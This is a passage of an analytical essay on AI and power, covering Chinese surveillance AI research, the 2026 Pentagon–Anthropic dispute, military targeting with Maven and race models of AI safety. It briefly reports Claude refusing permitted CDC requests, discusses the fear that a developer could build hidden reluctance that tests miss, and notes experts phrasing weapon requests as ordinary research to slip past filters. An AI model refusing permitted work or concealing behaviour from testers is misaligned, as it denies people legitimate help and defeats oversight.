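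Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* overstates the case, since Anthropic was unsure what the scientists wanted. One of them had asked for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous but could also lead to better vaccines. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such users are, but they show why filters work less well against experts. A trained biologist can ask for help with a weapon in the language of ordinary research, which is harder to refuse than a beginner's direct question.

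Only one of these cases involved a Fable or Mythos model, and it was an attempt to copy the model's abilities, so we can learn little from them about what a skilled attacker could do with the strongest AI. Anthropic's exercises with experts come closer, but they involved only 16 hours of work, while a group like Aum can spend years on repeated attempts.

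## Facial recognition and political control in China

Chinese police departments have advertised openly for the AI they want for more than a decade, whereas Aum Shinrikyo had to hide its laboratories. China's Ministry of Finance keeps a database of government contracts, and economists have used these records to measure whether a state gained early from AI for political control. This makes it the most closely measured case of its kind. The technology is facial recognition, software that matches a face on camera to an identity on file. Police in many countries use it to look for wanted criminals, but the ruthless conduct at issue here is using it to keep people from protesting.

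*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines data on unrest, government purchases and innovation in China. The unrest data cover 9,267 events between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a project that automatically extracts events from news reports. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were demands, such as a call for a change of policy, and threats, such as a threat to boycott. The purchase data come from a search of nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, which found 28,023 between facial-recognition companies and the police or other public security bodies. One municipal police department ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. The paper measures innovation by counting the new software that 7,837 facial-recognition companies had registered with the government.

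### Whether unrest led police to buy more

The researchers tracked each of China's prefectures, administrative areas usually centred on a city, quarter by quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (about 18 events), police AI contracts rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the following quarter. That is one extra contract for every 27 events, or roughly 0.7 extra contracts compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so police seem to have been reacting to it.

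But a booming city could have both more protests and more money for new technology. The researchers therefore looked for a cause of unrest unrelated to police budgets, and chose the weather. Suppose protests break out around China on a day when a thunderstorm happens to hit one of two similar cities. The storm changes how many people go out there. If police purchases in the two cities then diverge, the difference in unrest is the likely reason.

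The researchers combined 18 daily weather measurements with one another and with whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China that day. They used a statistical procedure called LASSO to pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest, then added up the predicted unrest for each quarter and compared it with police purchases in the next quarter. The estimated effect was 0.38 standard deviations, nearly twice the simple estimate. That figure is probably too high, because the procedure splits the data at random, and the median result over 100 different random starts was 0.24.

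The method fails if weather affects purchases in some other way. A flood might damage a city's finances or lead officials to install more cameras for emergencies. Adjusting for local income and government revenue barely changed the result, so the effect on finances is less of a concern.

Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This suggests they bought the software to use it, not just to impress their superiors.

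### Whether the purchases reduced later unrest

Police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less police AI would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather again, testing whether weather that usually brings people out to protest had less effect where the police already owned more AI.

Police AI weakened the effect of protest-prone weather on unrest. With an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in protest-prone weather increased unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With a stock one standard deviation larger, the same rise increased unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. A larger combined stock of AI and cameras cut the effect by more than half, while cameras without AI made no detectable difference.

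This is the weakest step in the argument. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from practically nothing to about a half. Unlike the weather, a city's stock of AI isn't accidental, and a city that bought a lot may also have changed its policing in other ways. To check, the researchers looked at AI bought by bodies such as schools, hospitals and public banks, and found no significant effect on unrest. This is reassuring, but both estimates are so imprecise that the difference between them could be due to chance.

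Smaller surges of unrest also don't mean that the country became much calmer. In a quarter with average weather, the same increase in police AI was associated with a fall in unrest of only 0.008 standard deviations, or about 0.15 of an event. The true reduction could be larger, since police buy more AI where they expect more unrest, but the study doesn't establish how much unrest AI prevented overall.

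The data on unrest include only events that reached the news. If cities with more police AI also got better at keeping protests out of the press, recorded unrest would fall even if real unrest didn't. The researchers consider this unlikely because they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently.

### Whether the contractors innovated more

A police contract gives a company money and, often, data. The company can use video from street cameras to train an algorithm that it later sells to shops. The researchers studied companies that won their first government contract from a public security body just after a quarter with above-median unrest in that body's prefecture. They treated these contracts as politically motivated, although the contracts contain no statement of motive.

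| Extra software products two years after the contract | All software | Commercial software |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with companies without such a contract | 10.7 | 5.1 |
| The same, using unrest predicted from the weather | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Compared with companies whose first contract came from another government body after similar unrest | 9.8 | 5.5 |
| The same, adjusted for company size and contract value | 4.0 | 2.0 |

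The first row shows an increase of nearly half. The estimates in the last row are much smaller, and neither is clearly different from zero. Beraja and colleagues reply that adjusting for the contract's value removes part of the benefit they want to measure, because money is part of how a contract helps. When they combined this adjustment with the weather method, the figures were similar (4.1 and 1.6) and statistically significant. So police contracts probably led to more commercial software, but perhaps only two products rather than five.

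The number of products is a weak measure of quality, though the results held when the researchers counted only new products and major upgrades. Companies with politically motivated contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting. Facial-recognition companies without contracts didn't appear to lose out. But the data cover only facial recognition, so the researchers couldn't see whether police money drew engineers away from other kinds of AI, such as medical software.

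### A loop between control and innovation

Beraja and colleagues propose that these effects reinforce each other. Unrest prompts police to buy AI, which makes later unrest less likely. The contracts also help companies write better software, which the police can then buy. They call the result "AI-tocracy", an entrenched autocracy that keeps innovating. They don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

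The researchers measured how much software the contractors wrote, but not whether the newer software was any better at preventing unrest. They also did not estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop. If every 100 police contracts improved the software enough to prompt 50 more, those 50 would prompt another 25, and so on, and the total would level off at 200. If every 100 contracts prompted 110 more, orders would grow with each round.

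The loop could weaken if AI succeeds in preventing unrest. Police in the study bought AI after unrest, so they would have less reason to buy more, unless fear of unrest is enough to keep them spending. Citizens can also adapt, for instance by organising online, where street cameras are no use. And entrepreneurs may hold back if they expect the government to seize what they build. The researchers mention Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba, who they say spent months in detention after angering the Communist Party, and they accept that such risks could outweigh the benefits of police contracts.

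The paper cites Soviet aerospace and imperial Germany's chemical industry as earlier examples of innovation under autocracy. Neither regime survived, so a loop of this kind need not be permanent.

### Generative AI in policing and censorship

The contracts in the study end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, traces later developments using procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. China's government is introducing AI in policing, courts and prisons, and is pushing courts to let AI recommend judgments and sentences. Online, AI systems delete banned posts within seconds. But more than 100 job advertisements for censors showed that companies still needed people to make cultural and political judgements.

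Censorship rules have created a market for AI too. Chinese law makes companies censor their own platforms, so Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built AI censorship tools, which they also sell to smaller firms. The government supports language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, which commercial developers have little reason to build. Its stated purpose is to monitor and control communication in those languages.

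Demand for such models may grow. China's Ethnic Unity Law, in force since the summer of 2026, makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce so broad a law. They also complain that many observers assume, without checking, that the surveillance system is ready to enforce it.

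The loop is harder to see with language models than with facial recognition. Facial-recognition companies need police video, but language models learn largely from text, and political control makes that text more expensive to use. Under a 2025 national standard that Ryan and colleagues describe, developers must exclude any source in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal or undesirable". They must also check at least 4,000 items from each body of training data by hand, and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Companies such as Z.ai have stayed close to the frontier anyway, so the burden is evidently bearable, but political control still adds to the cost of innovation in language models.

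Some of the new equipment may not work. Zhang (2026), in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*, reports that companies at a Beijing trade show in June exhibited cameras they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". Reading a motive from a face is an extraordinary claim, and it comes from the cameras' sellers. Police who want a pretext for detaining someone could still use an unreliable device.

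Rinaldi and Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, describe AI as a workaround for a fragmented security bureaucracy. Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security without unifying the agencies responsible for it, and AI platforms are supposed to let central leaders see more of what those agencies do. Rinaldi and Mei warn that this may create new vulnerabilities. One likely vulnerability is that leaders will rely on a system whose data still come from local officials with reasons to hide bad news.

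The government also sees generative AI as a danger to itself. According to Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), China's Ministry of State Security has warned that cheap, humanlike AI-written messages, produced on an industrial scale, could threaten the Party's rule. Xinhua's *China intensifies fight against AI-enabled crimes* (2026) reports that police investigated over 170 cases of AI-generated "online rumors" in the first half of the year and took action against more than 190 people. These numbers are small for a country of 1.4 billion, and the police decide what counts as a rumor. But if AI ever helps critics write messages more than it helps censors delete them, better AI will make political control harder.

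### Who buys surveillance AI

The same economists later studied the export trade in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), using company announcements and news reports to find 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The table shows averages for importers among the 100 largest economies.

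| Deals per importing country | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI as autocracies and weak democracies, but their economies are typically about three times as large. When Beraja and colleagues write that autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely" to import surveillance AI, they mean relative to those countries' imports of other advanced technology. After the researchers adjust for the size of the economies and the distance between trading partners, the two groups are about equally likely to buy surveillance AI from a given exporter. The less democratic countries stand out because they buy less advanced technology of other kinds, and because they buy about a quarter of their surveillance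 AI from China, compared with 9% for strong democracies.

Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to sign a facial recognition deal with a Chinese supplier in a year when unrest rose by one standard deviation. The study found no such pattern in strong democracies, or in sales from the United States. This is its best evidence that governments wanted the technology for political control.

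The evidence that it kept them in power is much weaker. Of the 21 less democratic countries that imported the most Chinese AI during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported the least. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. Elections also became less fair in countries that bought Chinese AI during unrest. The same seems to have happened with American AI, though that estimate is less certain. The researchers think that governments tightening political control buy AI and make elections less fair at the same time. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, a separate study of the telecommunications company Huawei, found that the effect of Huawei's technology on digital repression depends on a country's existing political institutions.

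### Whether repressive states benefit most

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) expected the features that make AI useful for repression to differ between democracies and autocracies, but they found no clear pattern across the six systems they compared.

| Country | System |
|---|---|
| United States | Flock Safety's network of cameras that read number plates |
| United Kingdom | Police vans with live facial recognition |
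| Netherlands | SlimmeCheck, which flagged possible welfare fraud in Amsterdam |
| Israel | Lavender, which recommended military targets in Gaza |
| China | The policing platform that tracks Uyghurs in Xinjiang |
| Russia | Sfera, which lets passengers pay for the Moscow metro with their faces |

Police in both democracies and autocracies have linked large databases together, and users in democracies have also ignored safeguards. American police must record why they search number-plate data, but they often give vague reasons. Israeli analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each target identified by Lavender. The United States also uses AI in war and has fallen out with Anthropic over it. The worst abuses did not require advanced AI. In Xinjiang, the system used simple rules to select people for detention, although the cameras feeding it were sophisticated.

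This supports judging governments by their conduct instead of their type, but it doesn't show which of them gained most. Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable abuse and left the features that restrain it for later work. They also didn't compare the systems' scale or impact, so a system that wrongly flags welfare claims can share a weakness with one that feeds mass detention. Restraint did matter in Amsterdam, which scrapped SlimmeCheck after audits for bias, but the American and British systems were still expanding.

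In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use. He argues that countries gain most by spreading such a technology throughout the economy over decades, and less by inventing it first or dominating one industry. Imperial Germany excelled at chemicals, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers by training large numbers of ordinary engineers and using better machinery in many industries. If Ding is right, even the world's best facial-recognition industry would add much less to China's wealth than everyday use of AI by ordinary firms. The industry could still give the government a great deal of power over its citizens.

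Ding has also argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it. But his explanation rests mainly on skills and training, and an autocracy can invest in those too. China's "AI Plus" plan, as Cowhig describes it, aims to spread AI through industry, government, research and everyday life. By mid-2026, over 500 million people in China had used AI applications, a little more than a third of the population. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted 115 million American adults as chatbot users in March, also about a third of the country's population. These figures measure slightly different things, and trying a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganising a factory around AI, but they give no sign that the more open society is far ahead.

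## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its last two limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and within days the department had labelled the company a risk to national security. If a government can do this to a supplier, it needs no new law to favour companies that set no limits. Amodei had argued that repression becomes easier when nobody is in a position to refuse an order, and in this dispute the refusal came from a company.

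### From contract to blacklisting

Anthropic's limits on military use predated the dispute, though news reports often describe the company as having asked the military for assurances. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects a target and fires without a human decision. The terms allowed many other uses, including offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The Pentagon saw no security risk in this arrangement. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

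That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon insisted on a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon said it didn't want to do either of the prohibited things, Fox News reported, but it would not accept a contract that ruled them out.

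On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened otherwise to designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. The second threat implied that the government could not do without a company that the first would label too dangerous to use.

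Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He made the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning, the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, was still emailing Amodei about contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

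### The government's case

Michael had set out the reasons for the designation in a four-page memo on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir, a maker of military software, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use. Michael also said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits, but only if officers telephoned for permission in real time. A commander would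 understandably find that condition unacceptable.

The fear that Anthropic could sabotage a military operation turned out to be poorly supported. Anthropic said it cannot reach, alter or switch off a model running on military systems, or read what soldiers type into it, and the government produced no evidence to the contrary. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. By the summer, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

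Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon will want newer models, and Anthropic, which decides how to train them, could build in a reluctance that tests miss. Claude had refused government work before. In 2025, it rejected some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The concern is reasonable, because a test covers only some of the situations a model will encounter. But it applies to every AI developer, and most of all to one that keeps its restrictions secret, whereas Anthropic had written its limits into a contract.

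The argument about democracy is stronger. Voters can remove a president, but they have no say over Anthropic's management, and Amodei himself lists AI companies among the actors who might misuse AI to gain power. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a company embedding itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

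Still, a supplier has a veto only if the customer can't go elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to one. "Lawful" may also be a weak limit where legislators have not kept up with the technology. Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that the EU's AI Act, for instance, excludes defence entirely. The democratic argument justifies ending the contract, but it doesn't explain why a firm that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude for its payroll.

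### Why two courts reached opposite results

The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. Challenges under these laws go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures at issue in her case on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, declined in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

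| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk, as the law defines it | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's right to due process | Did no harm, since Anthropic could respond afterwards |
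| Outcome | Designation and wider ban unlawful | Designation stays in force |

The difference in wording accounts for much of the disagreement. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), written for a technology trade body that backed Anthropic, explains that the appeals judges gave "manipulate" a neutral dictionary meaning, roughly to arrange or control skilfully. A company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks meets that definition, whatever its motives. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) also relied on the uncertainty caused by the dispute over the overseas operation.

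Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that Congress's wording describes a different kind of threat. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, made a similar point. She concluded that "manipulate" covers only deliberate subversion by deceptive means, because it appears in a list beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". A supplier that openly enforces its contract is not deceiving anyone. This seems the more natural reading of the list, although the phrase "any person" suggests that Congress wanted to reach further than foreign enemies.

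The courts do conflict on free speech. Lin relied on Hegseth's announcement, in which he accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and on Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk had grown as the company became more hostile in the press. The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished until it refused the clause. The refusal and Amodei's public statement came on the same day, so the timing doesn't show which one prompted the ban. The breadth of the ban reveals more about the motive, because a disagreement over contract terms explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop as well.

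Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it. He bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Those three cases are weak evidence unless we also know how many similar requests failed.

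### What rivals agreed to and what Anthropic lost

Other AI developers accepted the clause that Anthropic rejected, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he was judging a competitor's contract. Accepting "all lawful uses" doesn't make a supplier ruthless, since the laws of war and the constitutional limits on searches still apply, but it lets the customer's lawyers decide where the limits lie. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

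Constantin reports the Pentagon's technology chief as saying that 90% of the department's classified AI work had left Anthropic by 10 September. The rest was due to follow by October, and the department was introducing versions of other frontier models tuned for military use, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. These figures show that work moved away from Anthropic, but not how much the contracts were worth to OpenAI or anyone else.

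Losing its $200 million agreement cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year, but the wider ban threatened far more. In court, the company estimated that if all the measures against it stood, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other military-related clients, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US drug regulator. These figures come from Anthropic, which had a clear incentive to emphasise the damage. In April, the appeals judges thought the harm was "relatively contained".

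The worst did not happen, partly because Lin suspended the wider ban after 27 days. MeriTalk reported in April that the remaining designation still kept contractors from using Claude on defence contracts but did not stop Anthropic from serving other agencies. Project Glasswing started on 7 April, less than two weeks after Lin's order, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft among its partners. All three sell to the military, so Hegseth's original ban would have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

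The government also wanted the new model. White House officials discussed working together on Mythos that month, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. Judge Lin found this hard to reconcile with the government having a real fear of sabotage. The government's interest also suggests that Anthropic had unusual protection. A smaller company with an ordinary product would have had only the courts to rely on, and might have run out of money before they ruled.

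The threat of a broad ban can influence a supplier even if no court would uphold it. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from the military and $2 billion from firms that also work for the military. If it refuses a contract term and loses only its military sales, it loses $100 million. If there is also a 10% chance that a ban like Hegseth's takes effect, survives, and ends the other $2 billion in sales, the expected loss rises to $300 million. Many boards would give in, and outsiders might never learn that the company had dropped a limit.

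Henderson saw the same pressure in the narrower designation. She wrote that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". The majority's ruling makes that threat more credible than it was in February, because the government no longer has to show that a supplier intends harm.

### Maven and the war in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude. The military therefore still had Claude when the war began, though its leaders had just called the model a danger to the country.

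Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help staff find and choose targets. Google worked on the original Maven project but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, after thousands of its employees protested. Google's withdrawal delayed the programme at most, and the Pentagon continued with other companies without needing to penalise anyone.

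Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but whether humans could seriously review them depends partly on how many teams worked in parallel. With 100 teams, each could spend more than two hours on every target, while with five, each would have about seven minutes. Planners may also have checked many targets months before the war. The total also doesn't measure how much language models helped, since American forces bombed on a very large scale at the start of earlier wars without them. It would be more useful to compare the number of targets, and of mistakes, with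 what the same staff would have managed using older software.

### The strike on the school in Minab

One American strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. The cause is much less certain. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its own investigation.

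Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This could be true even if the officials are right. If an old database listed the building as a military site, the software might have worked as intended and still presented a school as a target. The failure would then lie with whoever maintained the database and whoever approved the strike without checking it. People may well have checked less carefully because the system looked authoritative, which would be over-reliance on AI even if the software had no fault.

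In remarks reported by The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one. He plausibly didn't know, because Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its models. Judge Lin noted that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. This weakens the company's position, because it has to rely on the military, or on a leak, to learn of a breach.

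Neither limit would have barred the use of Claude in the Minab strike, which killed Iranian schoolchildren. One limit covers surveillance of Americans, and the other covers autonomous warfare, which under the contract does not include strikes that a person approves. The Pentagon and Anthropic fought for months over uses that the Pentagon said it didn't want, but both accepted the use involved in the deadliest reported failure of the war. Stricter suppliers would therefore not be enough to prevent such deaths. Checking how old the intelligence is and giving people enough time to question a target would probably do more.

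### Whether early military use brought a lasting advantage

Anthropic entered classified military systems early, under a contract with two limits, and lost nearly all of that work in about six months. The Pentagon had given its staff 180 days from early March to remove Claude, and they overran by only a few weeks. That was fast for a large bureaucracy at war, and it suggests that one frontier model can replace another without much difficulty. If so, the companies that took over the work could lose it just as quickly. Palantir looks safer, because changing the model inside Maven is probably easier than replacing Maven.

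Faster targeting gives the United States an advantage over any enemy without similar tools, but the software may be the easiest part to copy. Open-weight models trail the most advanced models by months, and a rival army could build a targeting system around one. The satellites, aircraft and missiles would be much harder to obtain. AI therefore adds most to the power of states that already have expensive armed forces, however scrupulous they are.

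The Pentagon may keep its power over suppliers for longer. The wider ban was in force for less than a month before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it illegal. Another court found the narrower designation lawful, so it will stay in place while Anthropic waits for an answer from the full appeals court. Even if Anthropic eventually wins, a supplier negotiating with the Pentagon now has to plan for the possibility of months of litigation if it refuses.

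## Competition between AI companies and the incentive to cut safety

The Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop safeguards, but a company may also drop one without government pressure because it fears losing to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this incentive mathematically. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and a team that takes fewer precautions gets there sooner.

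### The race model

Each team receives a random skill level, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins the race. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If a team wins with a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster, which the winner suffers along with everyone else.

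A team counts its own success as 1, a disaster as 0, and a rival's success as 1 minus its enmity. At enmity 0 it doesn't mind who succeeds, and at enmity 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others pick.

More competing teams usually mean more danger. When nobody knows how skilled anyone is, a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by about the same amount whether there are two teams or five. But the added risk from a team's own AI matters only if that team wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five, so each team has less reason to avoid cutting safety as the number of teams grows.

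Knowledge can also be dangerous. The table gives the model's chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and skill varies between 0 and 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% |

When skills are public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. At enmity 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If it were more careful, the second team would gain by taking risks to overtake it. Teams that don't know anyone's skill, including their own, can't tell whether the race is close, so they avoid the extreme risks of a close race. Both patterns have exceptions. For example, if teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams then take large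 risks and a weak team seldom beats many others.

### One careful team and one reckless team

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity but noted that the model could allow it to differ between teams. In the simplest case, there are two teams with skill between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own skill or its rival's. Suppose the careful team has enmity 0.5 and would much rather see its rival succeed than see a disaster, while the reckless team has enmity 1 and considers a disaster no worse than losing.

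The careful team's safety level is *a*, the reckless team's is *r*, and the gap between them is *d*. The reckless team wins with probability 1 − (1 − *d*)²/2. The careful team has no reason to change its safety level when (1 − *d*)/2 = *a* − *r*/2, and the reckless team has no reason to change its own when 1 − (1 − *d*)²/2 = (1 − *d*)*r*. Together these conditions give 7*d*² − 10*d* + 1 = 0, so *d* is about 0.11, *r* about 0.68 and *a* about 0.78.

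| Race | Careful team's safety | Reckless team's safety | Reckless team's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful teams | 1.00 | – | – | 0% |
| One of each | 0.78 | 0.68 | 60% | 28% |
| One of each, but the careful team refuses to cut safety | 1.00 | 0.82 | 67% | 12% |
| Two reckless teams | – | 0.50 | 50% each | 50% |

In this example, competition leads the careful team to drop from full safety to 0.78, although its values haven't changed. It also selects for recklessness, because the reckless team now wins 60% of the time instead of half. The change in behaviour matters far more. If a coin toss picked the winner and the teams kept the same safety levels, the chance of disaster would still be 27%.

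The third row describes a careful team that commits to full safety and sticks to it. It loses more often, but the chance of disaster falls by more than half, partly because the reckless team has a bigger advantage and less need to cut corners. The careful team is also better off by its own standards, scoring 0.61 on average instead of 0.52, because it prefers a rival's success to a disaster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly rejects the view that racing is in a country's interest whatever its opponent does, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. In the two-team example, though, the commitment helps only if the reckless team sees and believes it.

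*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. This risk grows with the number of competitors. Suppose each of ten companies has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe and releasing it. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one company will do so, even though all ten are equally careful.

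There is some evidence that people behave as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's last move, and their attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. A player in a simplified game has much less to lose than a chief executive, but the result suggests that a company's position in the race can make it ruthless, whatever the character of its managers.

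### When recklessness stops paying

In the race model, a reckless team suffers only if it wins and causes a disaster. Real companies can suffer for recklessness much sooner. *To regulate or not* (2019) adds a risk of setbacks to the team itself, which grows the more often the team skips precautions. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams divide a market in proportion to their speed, but a team caught ignoring safety earns nothing.

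Suppose two teams split a $100 million market in proportion to how fast they work. Precautions cost $5 million, and a team that skips them works 1.5 times as fast. Against a careful rival, a careful team earns $45 million, while a reckless team earns $60 million if nobody finds out. If a team that is caught earns nothing, recklessness is less profitable than care once the chance of exposure exceeds 25%.

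Sharing the winnings helps too, because it lowers enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the race model to study this. In the two-team example, reducing both teams' enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to zero.

Theorists disagree about whether the fear of a catastrophe that would hit everyone can stop a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race indefinitely if the shared risk is low but not if it is high. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that players race however large the catastrophe would be. The disagreement seems to depend on whether a firm expects its restraint to change anything. Waiting makes the firm safer if its rival would slow down too. But if the rival will release the same dangerous system anyway, the firm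 suffers the catastrophe whether it races or waits, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision.

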